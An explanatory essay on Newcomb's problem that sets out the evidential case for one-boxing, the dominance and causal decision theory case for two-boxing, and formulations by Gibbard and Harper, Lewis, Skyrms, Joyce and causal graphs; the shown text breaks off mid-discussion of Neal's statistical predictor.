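# Two-Boxing Rules in Decision Theory and Whether They Are More Rational Than Policy-Based Rules

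## What is Newcomb's problem, and what does a decision rule have to settle?

Decision theory is the study of what a person should choose, given what she wants and believes. Decision theorists don't evaluate the wants themselves. A decision rule specifies which option or options an agent may choose in a decision problem, given her beliefs and preferences. The best-known rules agree about nearly all everyday choices but disagree about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes of money that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. People who follow rules that evaluate each act by what it would cause take both boxes, while people who follow rules that evaluate the plan or way of deciding behind the act take only one. After more than fifty years, decision theorists still disagree about which kind of rule is more rational.

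Newcomb never published the puzzle himself. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with him, recalls that Newcomb invented it to test his own ideas and would have taken just the one box: "why fight a God-like being?" According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in the 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

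### The set-up

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps the contents of whatever she takes. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied her and predicted her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. She knows all of this except which prediction it made.

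| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In a restatement printed in Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick gives no figure for the predictor's accuracy and describes the agent only as having "enormous confidence" in it. Nozick also closed a loophole by specifying that the predictor puts no money in the opaque box if it expects the agent to leave her choice to a random event, such as a coin toss.

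Short versions of Newcomb's problem leave out important conditions. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists thirteen of them. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent deliberates, and nothing she thinks or does afterwards affects their contents. Neal wants her to have ample time to think after the boxes are filled, because any earlier thinking might have influenced the prediction. Some of Gardner's readers had seen that this timing matters. They would try hard to settle on one box if the predictor was still watching them make up their minds, but would take both if it had finished before they first heard of the problem.

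The agent also knows how accurate the predictor is, and it is equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two. Nothing else she knows about herself, such as a first inclination towards one box or a memory of Nozick's arguments, should change her estimate of that accuracy. She cares only about the money she gets on this occasion, so she has no reason to build a reputation with the predictor. Whether anyone could make such a predictor is a separate question, and the rules conflict even when the predictor is far from perfect.

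### The expected-utility argument for one box

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the agent's options, states are the ways the world might be, and an act and a state together determine an outcome. The agent's credence in a state is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1, and her utility for an outcome is a number that represents how much she wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, an online essay, gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 20% likely. Without an umbrella, his utility is 10 if it stays dry and −5 if it rains. With one, his utility is 8 if it stays dry and 2 if it rains. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and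 carrying it has an expected utility of 6.8, so he should leave it at home.

His choice has no bearing on the weather. In Newcomb's problem the agent's choice is evidence about the state, and evidential decision theory (EDT) takes account of that. It ranks acts by expected utility conditional on the act:

EU(A) = Cr(S₁ | A) × U(A and S₁) + Cr(S₂ | A) × U(A and S₂) + …

Here Cr(S | A) stands for her credence in state S on the supposition that she performs act A. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and, for simplicity, that each dollar is worth one unit of utility:

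- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

With a predictor that is 99% accurate, one-boxing has an expected payoff $979,000 higher than two-boxing. If the predictor's accuracy is R, the expected payoff in dollars is 1,000,000R for one-boxing and 1,001,000(1 − R) + 1,000R for two-boxing, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000R is greater than 1,001,000, or when R is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to do slightly better than a coin toss. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner had worked out the same cutoff. The cutoff is one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one, so it depends on the ratio of the prizes. With $500,000 in the transparent box, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

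The predictor is required to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers because the evidential argument needs a forecast that varies with the choice, and high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that. Suppose 99 in every 100 people take one box, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, but the million is in the box whatever the agent does, so under EDT she should take both boxes and collect $1,001,000.

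One of the letter writers, the political scientist William Riker, suggested that people who choose differently have different utility curves for money. The cutoff does shift if utility is not proportional to dollars. But Nozick answered that a one-boxer and a two-boxer may make all the same choices among ordinary gambles, and in that case different utility curves cannot explain their disagreement.

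### The dominance argument for two

One option dominates another if it does better in every state of the world, and each column of the payoff table is one state. If the million is there, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing brings $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing brings nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in both states, so it dominates. This argument uses no probabilities, so making the predictor more accurate doesn't weaken it.

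Nozick's 1969 essay brought two standard principles of decision theory, dominance and maximising expected utility, into open conflict. Before then, a decision theorist could regard them as compatible.

Everyone in the debate accepts that dominance reasoning sometimes goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. His mistake is to treat passing as a fixed fact when studying would make it more likely. Dominance reasoning therefore requires the states to be independent of the acts. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, traces the split between the main theories to two meanings of "independent". States are evidentially independent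 of an act if performing it would not change the agent's credence in them, and causally independent if performing it has no influence on them. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the agent's choice but evidentially dependent on it.

A one-boxer will want to allow dominance reasoning only where the states are evidentially independent of the act. Nozick stated this position in his original essay and saw an argument for it. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", the act gives no evidence about which holds, and neither option dominates, because two-boxing pays more if the predictor is wrong and one-boxing pays more if it is right. Nozick still rejected the position because of cases like the following.

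Nozick imagined a man who knows that his father is either S or T. S carried a gene for a painful disease that kills people in their mid-thirties, and the gene also inclines people towards scholarly life. T had neither the gene nor the inclination. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he is going to fall ill. Choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice can change what he and others believe about his parentage, but not the parentage itself. Nozick concluded that dominance fails only where acts influence the states, and that it therefore holds in Newcomb's problem.

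The example is strong, but a defender of EDT can question its assumption that the decision gives the man evidence about his genes beyond what his known liking for academic life already provides. Nozick was cautious about the example for a different reason. He wrote that a clear case cannot settle an unclear one unless the person who offers it also explains why the unclear case is less clear. He asked the same of the one-boxers who had written in to say that the agent might as well be moving first, in full view of the predictor.

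*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains another argument for two-boxing. Suppose the agent has a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and can signal which choice would be better for her. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent can follow this advice without looking for the signal, or even without having the friend. A person usually has to act on her beliefs because she cannot tell which option is best given all the facts, but the two-boxer says that here she can tell. The one-boxer answers that a rational choice serves the agent's goals given what she believes, and she believes that she will almost certainly get a million if she takes one box.

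Both sides can accept each other's arithmetic, but they disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating expected utility. One option is to use the agent's credences conditional on each act. The other is to use credences that vary with the act only where the act would influence the state. Causal decision theory (CDT), the family of rules that rank acts by the outcomes each would be expected to cause, uses the second kind. With these probabilities, expected-utility and dominance reasoning again recommend the same act.

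### How people divide

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that "these people seem to divide almost evenly" over what it is. The letters to *Scientific American* were less evenly split. Of the first 148 from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four held that the predictor could not exist, and five proposed to cheat. These readers chose to write in, so the ratio is weak evidence of what other people think.

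Professional philosophers lean the other way, towards two-boxing, though fewer than half favour it. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on the most recent PhilPapers Survey, from 2020, which asked "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). The question didn't specify the sums of money or the predictor's accuracy. Of the 1,071 philosophers who answered, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% towards one, and 30.8% gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). These figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option. Among those who picked a single side, about 56% were two-boxers. A further 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer, more than for any other of the survey's forty main questions.

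### Acts, policies and rules

People disagree partly because they are judging different things. Some ask whether taking both boxes is the right act now that the contents are fixed, while others ask which policy, meaning a plan for every situation the agent might meet, would be best to have. A person who could choose her policy before the predictor examined her would have an excellent causal reason to choose one-boxing, since her choice would help to put the million in the box.

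Defenders of CDT can accept that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box when the time comes. Someone who follows a policy-based rule holds instead that if one-boxing belongs to the best policy, it is the right act, even after the predictor has left. The same test can therefore give different answers for acts and for dispositions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a volume of essays, describes Greene's "success-first" approach, which would assess decision theories by how well they bring about what is of ultimate value. Applied to dispositions to choose, this test favours one-boxing, even when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the money.

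A decision rule is more general than an act or a policy because it has to cover every decision problem, not only Newcomb's problem. For example, someone who follows the crude rule "always leave $1,000 behind" makes the same choice in Newcomb's problem as a follower of EDT, but she would also leave $1,000 behind when no predictor was involved. The choice a rule recommends in one problem is therefore at most evidence about the rule.

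It also matters whether a decision rule is meant as a standard of right choice, which specifies what makes an option correct, or as a procedure, which gives the steps a person follows to decide. A driver who stopped to multiply credences by utilities before braking would hit the car in front. She does better to brake out of habit, but expected utility can still be the standard by which braking is correct. Newcomb's problem complicates this distinction because the predictor responds to how the agent decides. A two-boxer can consistently say that a person who expects to meet the predictor should train herself in a procedure that leads her to take one box, and that taking one box is still wrong by the correct standard because it forgoes $1,000.

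Philosophers who want to rank the rules themselves have mostly relied on three standards: payoff, coherence, and reflective stability. Judged by payoff, a rule is better if its users get more of what they want. Judged by coherence, a rule is defective if it leaves its user with no option she can settle on, or has her accept a series of offers that together lose her money. Judged by reflective stability, a rule is better if an agent who used it to choose among rules would keep it. Applying any of these standards requires first deciding what to hold fixed. To compare payoffs, for instance, one must either give a one-boxer and a two-boxer the same boxes, in which case the two-boxer gets $1,000 more, or let the predictor fill the boxes for each of them, in which case the one-boxer almost always gets far more.

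## How do causal rules arrive at two-boxing?

A follower of CDT takes as given everything her choice cannot influence and asks what each act would add. She cannot influence what is in the opaque box, and taking the transparent box as well would add $1,000, so she takes both. Philosophers have formalized this reasoning in several ways, which differ mainly in how they represent influence.

### Asking what would happen

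Robert Stalnaker proposed the earliest of these formulas in a 1972 letter to his fellow philosopher David Lewis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, worked it out and made it public. When a person weighs a major decision, Gibbard and Harper wrote, it is rational for her to ask of each act what would happen if she performed it. Each answer is a counterfactual, a statement of the form "if I were to do A, O would happen", which logicians write as A □→ O. The expected utility of an act is then:

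EU(A) = Cr(A □→ O₁) × U(O₁) + Cr(A □→ O₂) × U(O₂) + …

Here O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, U(O₁) is the agent's utility for O₁, and Cr(A □→ O₁) is her credence that O₁ would come about if she did A. EDT uses the same formula but replaces this credence with her credence in O₁ conditional on A. Gibbard and Harper called the evidential quantity an act's "value", meaning its worth as news, and the causal quantity its "utility", meaning its effectiveness in getting her what she wants.

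*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the two kinds of credence with Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons programme. If the programme had succeeded in 1944, Hitler would probably have used the bomb. But if it did succeed in 1944, something must have kept him from using it, perhaps sabotage, because we know he never used one. To assess the first conditional, we change one fact and trace its consequences forward, whereas for the second we add a fact to what we know and adjust our other beliefs to fit.

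In Newcomb's problem, the statement "if I were to take only the opaque box, I would get $1,000,000" is true exactly when the million is already in that box, so the agent's credence in the statement equals her credence that the million is there. The same goes for "if I were to take both boxes, I would get $1,001,000". The predictor's accuracy therefore does not favor one act over the other.

Whether causal rules recommend two-boxing depends on how one reads the counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines someone who faces a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. One could tell her that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have a million dollars. One could also tell her that the opaque box was empty, so if she had taken only that box, she would have left with nothing. Many people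 can hear both statements as true. Causalists, who defend CDT, use the second reading because it holds fixed everything except her choice and its effects. The first is called a backtracking reading because it revises the past to fit the supposed act.

Backtracking counterfactuals are legitimate English. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a critique of Gibbard and Harper's position, gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep who went to bed at midnight and got up at 8am. He can truly say that if he had got up at 6am, he would have gone to bed at 10pm. The critic nevertheless allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate the reading they want. But a stipulated reading is part of the rule, so it cannot also be an argument for it. With backtracking counterfactuals and a perfect predictor, the same formula would give $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two. Causalists therefore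 need another reason to hold the past fixed, and they have usually found it in medical examples such as the smoking lesion.

### Lewis's formula

Gibbard and Harper's formula can give the wrong result if there is no fact about which outcome an act would bring about. Gallow's example is a terrible bet on a coin toss: you pay $100 and get back $1 if the coin lands heads. Because the coin might land either way, perhaps it is neither true that you would lose $99 if you took the bet nor true that you would lose $100. If you are sure of this, your credence in each counterfactual is zero. The bet's expected utility is then zero, the same as that of refusing it, so the formula permits you to take it.

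Lewis avoided this problem in his 1981 paper "Causal Decision Theory". His formula uses dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. He spelled them out as lists of counterfactuals about chances, with one counterfactual for each act. For the coin bet, the relevant hypothesis is that if you took the bet you would have a 50% chance of losing $99 and a 50% chance of losing $100, and that if you refused you would lose nothing. Taking the bet is then worth −$99.50. Lewis's general formula is:

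EU(A) = Cr(K₁) × U(A and K₁) + Cr(K₂) × U(A and K₂) + …

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, and Cr(K₁) is the agent's credence that K₁ is true. U(A and K₁) is how good it would be to do A if K₁ were true, averaged over the possible results where K₁ leaves them to chance. Cr(K₁) is unconditional, so it is the same whichever act she is evaluating. Replacing it with Cr(K₁ | A), her credence in K₁ conditional on the act, turns the formula into EDT. The two rules therefore agree whenever her acts give her no evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true.

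In Newcomb's problem the agent has to consider two dependency hypotheses. The opaque box contains the million on K₁ and is empty on K₂, whichever act she chooses. She gives zero credence to hypotheses on which the million's presence depends on her choice, because she knows that her choice has no effect on what is in the boxes.

Let q be her credence that the million is there, and let each dollar be worth one unit of utility:

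- One box: 1,000,000 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 1,000,000q
- Two boxes: 1,001,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

| Credence that the million is there (q) | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

EDT's figures for a 99% accurate predictor, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, appear in different rows of this table. A follower of EDT evaluates each act with the credence she would have if she learned that she was performing it, so she sets q at 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing. A follower of CDT uses the same q for both acts, so she compares figures within a row.

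The derivation therefore needs no special premise about the predictor. It holds however accurate the predictor is, however it works, and however likely the agent is to choose either option, provided that her choice doesn't affect the contents and she prefers more money to less. The predictor's record does affect what she should expect to win. If she is nearly certain that she will take both boxes, she should set q near 0.01 and expect about $11,000. She can see that this is much worse than a million, but she still takes both boxes because she thinks the opaque box is probably empty and taking it alone would be worth only about $10,000.

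Some philosophers think that a perfect predictor would change matters, because the choice would then be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, as it says Howard Sobel does too, that this description leaves out what the agent would have received by choosing differently. Someone who takes one box from a perfect predictor is certain to get $1,000,000, but she would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. A one-boxer can reply that nobody ever collects that sum from a perfect predictor. The causalist accepts this but still counts the $1,001,000 she would have received.

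### When dominance reasoning is valid

Lewis's formula also shows when dominance reasoning is safe. Suppose one act has a better result than another on every dependency hypothesis. The formula multiplies the two results by the same credence on each hypothesis, so the better act must also have the higher total. The proof requires the same credences for both acts, so it fails for states that the acts can influence.

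The student who argued that he might as well not study for his exam used the states "I will pass" and "I will fail". *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the following numbers for a decision like his:

| | Utility if he passes | Utility if he fails | Credence that he would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 | 0.9 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | 0.2 |

Not studying dominates, but its expected utility is 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, while the expected utility of studying is 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1.

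His mistake is easier to see with dependency hypotheses in place of "pass" and "fail". Suppose he is sure that studying would not make him fail. His credences then imply a 0.2 credence that he would pass whether or not he studied, 0.7 that he would pass only if he studied, and 0.1 that he would fail either way.

| | Would pass either way (0.2) | Would pass only by studying (0.7) | Would fail either way (0.1) | Expected utility |
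|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 | 0.1 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 | −0.6 |

The totals are the same as before, but studying is better in the middle column, so not studying no longer dominates. When the student divided the possibilities into passing and failing, he hid the case where his effort would make the difference.

Causalists therefore allow dominance reasoning only when the states are causally independent of the acts, as the contents of the opaque box are. They don't allow it merely because every state is logically compatible with every act. The student could pass or fail whether or not he studied, but dominance reasoning fails in his case because studying affects his chance of passing.

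The condition also gives causalists an answer to the one-boxer who prefers the states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". The agent influences which of those states holds. If the predictor has forecast one-boxing, she would make the forecast right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. She has no influence over what is in the box, so a causalist will use the states that describe its contents.

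A dominant act can be better by different amounts in different states. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners held apart each decide whether to confess. In the version from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a prisoner whose partner confesses gets five years if she confesses too and eight if she stays silent. If her partner stays silent, she goes free by confessing and gets one year by staying silent. Confessing therefore saves her three years if her partner confesses and one year if not. If p is her credence that her partner confesses, confessing saves her 1 + 2p years on average, which is positive for any p.

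Now suppose she thinks her partner is so similar to her that there is an 80% chance they will make the same choice. Under EDT, her expected sentence is four years if she confesses and 2.4 years if she stays silent, so she should stay silent. Gibbard and Harper pointed out that such a prisoner faces a Newcomb problem, as did Lewis a year later. Her partner's decision plays the role of the prediction, because her choice is evidence about it but doesn't affect it.

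### The smoking lesion

Evidential independence is easier to define than causal independence. An agent's credences determine whether one proposition is evidence for another, but philosophers disagree about what causation is, and Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. Causalists accept this difficulty because they think a purely evidential rule leads to bad choices when an act is a symptom of something it doesn't cause.

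Their standard example comes from the history of tobacco. By the 1950s people knew that smokers got cancer far more often than non-smokers. Tobacco companies promoted the idea that the cancer came from a gene that also made people want to smoke, not from smoking itself. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), a dissertation on the foundations of CDT, lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" with Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma as well-known counterexamples to evidential theories. Later versions often replace the gene with a genetic lesion. Smoking does cause cancer, but the example concerns someone who is convinced that it doesn't.

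Suppose this person would enjoy smoking a little and would hate to have cancer. She thinks that 80% of people who smoke get cancer and that 20% of people who don't smoke get it, entirely because of the gene. With the utilities in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, her decision looks like this:

| | Utility with cancer | Utility without cancer | Credence in cancer given the act | Expected utility under EDT |
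|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 | 0.8 | −7 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 | 0.2 | −2 |

Under EDT, not smoking has a much higher expected value than smoking. Under CDT, she uses the same credence in cancer, c, for both acts because she thinks smoking doesn't affect whether she gets cancer. Smoking is then worth −9c + (1 − c) = 1 − 10c, and not smoking is worth −10c. Smoking is better by one unit whatever c is, just as two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

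If she gives up smoking on EDT's advice, she loses a pleasure and gains no protection from cancer. She only avoids evidence about a gene that she has or lacks whether or not she smokes. Lewis called this "managing the news". In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow contrasts improving the world with giving oneself good news about it. EDT would give her the same advice, with the same probabilities and utilities, if smoking did cause cancer. Causalists think a decision rule should distinguish those two situations.

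Causalists find the smoking lesion useful because its verdict is easier to accept than two-boxing. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses it as a running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial, and considers Newcomb's problem far more controversial. The smoking lesion persuades many people that correlation alone is a poor reason to avoid an act.

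It is less clear how much the smoking lesion supports two-boxing. Defenders of EDT can reply, as they do to Nozick's example of the inherited disease, that the smoker's craving already provides the evidence about her genes, so EDT would let her smoke. A one-boxer can also agree that she should smoke but deny that Newcomb's problem is alike, because the prediction depends on how the agent decides and the gene doesn't. The smoking lesion is therefore stronger evidence against judging acts by correlations alone than for preferring CDT to every rival.

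### Skyrms, Joyce and causal graphs

Brian Skyrms wanted to avoid relying on counterfactuals that he had not analysed, because ordinary speakers use them in more than one way. He divided the world into factors the agent cannot influence at the time of her decision and factors she can. In his version each K is a full specification of the factors outside her influence, and each C is a possible specification of the factors within it. One first calculates how good the act would be for a given K:

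U(A and K) = Cr(C₁ | K and A) × U(C₁ and K and A) + Cr(C₂ | K and A) × U(C₂ and K and A) + …

Skyrms then averages the results over the Ks, weighting each by the agent's unconditional credence in it, as in Lewis's formula. In Newcomb's problem, K specifies what is in the opaque box, and C specifies how much money the agent ends up with. The contents and her choice together determine the sum, so Skyrms's calculation again gives 1,000,000q for one-boxing and 1,000,000q + 1,000 for two-boxing.

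Sobel and James Joyce used a method called imaging, which redistributes an agent's credences over possible worlds (complete ways things might be). Conditioning on one-boxing discards the worlds in which the agent takes both boxes and scales up her credences in the rest. Imaging on one-boxing instead moves the credence of each two-boxing world to the world that would have been actual if she had taken one box there, with the contents of the boxes unchanged.

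Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor is 99% accurate:

| Possible world | Her credence | Conditional on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, million there | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Takes one box, opaque box empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Takes both, million there | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes both, opaque box empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

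Conditioning raises her credence in the million from 0.5 to 0.99, while imaging leaves it at 0.5. Joyce's formula for the expected utility of an act uses the imaged credences:

EU(A) = Crᴬ(W₁) × U(W₁) + Crᴬ(W₂) × U(W₂) + …

W₁, W₂ and so on are the possible worlds, U(W₁) is the agent's utility for W₁, and Crᴬ(W₁) is her credence in W₁ after imaging on act A. In this example, one box is worth $500,000 and two boxes are worth $501,000. When an act's result depends on chance, imaging can divide a world's credence among several others.

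The most recent formulation uses causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first has a direct effect on the second. Each variable also has an equation that gives its value in terms of the variables that affect it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator, written do(A = a), represents an intervention that deletes the equation for A and replaces A with the value a in all the other equations. The variables that A affects may change, but the causes of A stay as they were.

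Sjölander defines CDT as choosing the act a with the highest E(U | do(A = a)), the expected utility if an intervention set the act to a. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the expected utility among agents who in fact do a. In the smoking lesion problem, the intervention removes the lesion's effect on smoking, so smoking no longer provides evidence about who has the lesion.

For Newcomb's problem, let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor forecasts two-boxing and 0 if it forecasts one-boxing. With the usual sums of money, the agent's payoff is:

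U = 1,000 × A + 1,000,000 × (1 − Y)

Sjölander's graph has no arrow from the act to the prediction, because the prediction comes first. Setting the act A therefore doesn't change the prediction Y, and changing A from 0 to 1 adds exactly $1,000. The act and the prediction are still correlated, because the graph has arrows to both from the agent's decision theory and from other facts about her, such as her age and education. Intervening on her decision theory could change the prediction, but CDT, as Sjölander defines it, evaluates interventions on the act.

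### Where the formulations differ

Gallow orders versions of causal decision theory by how much they assume about what would happen. Gibbard and Harper assume that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would bring. Lewis and Skyrms assume only that there is a fact about what the chances would be, although Lewis had misgivings even about that. Sobel and Joyce allow that there may be no fact even about the chances. Joyce says, for example, that the actual facts don't settle the chance that a child you never had would have become a dentist. The formulas agree when there are facts of the required kind and the agent has no unusual evidence about the future.

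Causalists disagree about how much these differences matter. Lewis thought that he and the others "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls that as a young supporter of CDT he found this too ecumenical and argued against it in a 1982 paper comparing Lewis with Sobel. Armendt counted four versions and thought them very similar in spirit, but with philosophically significant differences.

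One practical difference concerns foreknowledge, such as learning from a reliable oracle how a future coin toss will land. According to *Decision and foreknowledge*, rules that Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern have proposed depart from orthodox CDT only when the agent has such knowledge. Lewis considered these cases much harder for decision theory than Newcomb's problem.

Sjölander's version also differs in defining CDT by an act's average effect in a population. If smoking were good for most people and bad for the rest, everyone who followed that rule and knew the averages would smoke. Sjölander therefore proposes a separate rule, personal decision theory, for an agent who wants to maximise her own utility. In Lewis's formula, the agent's credences already concern her own situation, so she can take account of anything she knows about how smoking would affect her. Sjölander suspects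 that some earlier authors understood CDT in this individual way without saying so.

Philosophers also disagree about the name "causal decision theory". It is not quite accurate to say, as CDT's defenders often do, that the theory judges acts by their effects. In an example from Brian Hedden that Gallow discusses, you want a window broken and someone else's rock is already about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would then cause the window to break, but under CDT you should save yourself the effort, because the window will break whether or not you throw. Hedden concludes that "counterfactual decision theory" would be a better name. Gallow defends the old one on the ground that "causal" refers to what an agent can influence, not to everything she would count as having caused.

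These disagreements do not affect the verdict on Newcomb's problem. The opaque box's contents and the agent's choice together determine exactly how much money she gets, so there are no unsettled outcomes or chances for the formulas to treat differently. She has no foreknowledge, and she knows that her choice has no influence on the contents. On every version, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. Any of these formulas would yield one-boxing only if one changed what she believes about her influence over the boxes or adopted a backtracking reading of what would happen if she took only one.

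## Can a causal rule recommend one box, or an evidential rule two?

Both can happen, depending on what the agent believes. CDT recommends one box if she thinks her choice might well affect what is in the opaque box, and EDT recommends two if she thinks her choice gives her no new evidence about what is in it. The standard description of Newcomb's problem rules out both beliefs, but it leaves open how the predictor works and how well the agent knows her own mind. Philosophers have filled in those details in ways that lead CDT to recommend one box or EDT to recommend two.

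### A predictor that uses statistics

Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, thinks Newcomb's problem is science fiction that no real person will ever face. Neal, a statistician, responds by describing a predictor that someone with enough money and few scruples could build today. It sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then predicts their choices from how often people in each category take one box. Neal expects that rate to vary between categories because groups of people differ on average in most of their habits.

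The predictor can't learn these rates by asking people what they would do, because their answers often differ from what they actually do. It has to stage the choice for a sample of people, show them faked evidence that its forecasts are, say, 80% accurate, and observe what they choose. If it can't predict their choices that accurately, it tries again with a lower figure, until it can achieve the accuracy it claims.

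Suppose that 5% of people in one category take one box, and 55% of people in another do. The first category contains 80% of the population and the second contains 20%. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in each category, it will be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can make these figures equal by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one. It will then be right 77% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. At that accuracy, one-boxing is worth $770,000 under EDT and two-boxing $231,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing and conflicts with CDT.

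The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran something close to a staged trial in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and that 92% of people who chose the single box had found the prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. No such program existed, and the stakes were only about a dollar, but 65% took one box. They found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have predicted the choices correctly about 70% of the time. Neal thinks that figure is probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

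The chooser's knowledge of herself is a bigger obstacle. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a philosophy graduate student takes both boxes from an oracle that is right 99% of the time, and finds the opaque one empty. The oracle had asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. She knew that nearly all such students take both boxes, so before choosing she could work out that the opaque box was empty. Her choice gave her no further evidence, so she should have taken both under EDT as well.

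The rules conflict only if the chooser doesn't know too much about the predictor's method. Neal shows that if she knows nothing that distinguishes her category from the others, she should expect the predictor to be exactly as accurate about her as about everyone else. The rules can still conflict if she knows slightly more than this. In one of his examples, the predictor is 70% accurate overall, and the chooser knows that she belongs to a category containing 20% of people but has no idea how common one-boxing is in either category. She should put the predictor's accuracy about her at 63%, which is still far above EDT's cutoff of 50.05%.

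### Neal's case for two boxes

Neal thinks everyone should take both boxes from a statistical predictor. He starts from the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees with CDT, and changes it in steps until it resembles Newcomb's problem.

In Neal's first variation, everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. The lesion makes people more likely to smoke only by influencing which decision rule they follow. A smoker therefore has no craving that could reveal the lesion before she chooses, so her choice is evidence about whether she will get cancer. EDT seems to recommend that she abstain. Neal thinks she should still smoke, because abstaining would not remove the lesion.

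Next he describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It puts the million in every opaque box if most people take one box, and in none if most take two. A participant learns that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice. If she thinks both are equally likely and sees herself as typical, taking one box raises her credence in the million from 50% to 80%. One-boxing is then worth $800,000 under EDT and two-boxing $201,000. Yet everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. A two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty only because she treats her own choice as evidence of what most people choose.

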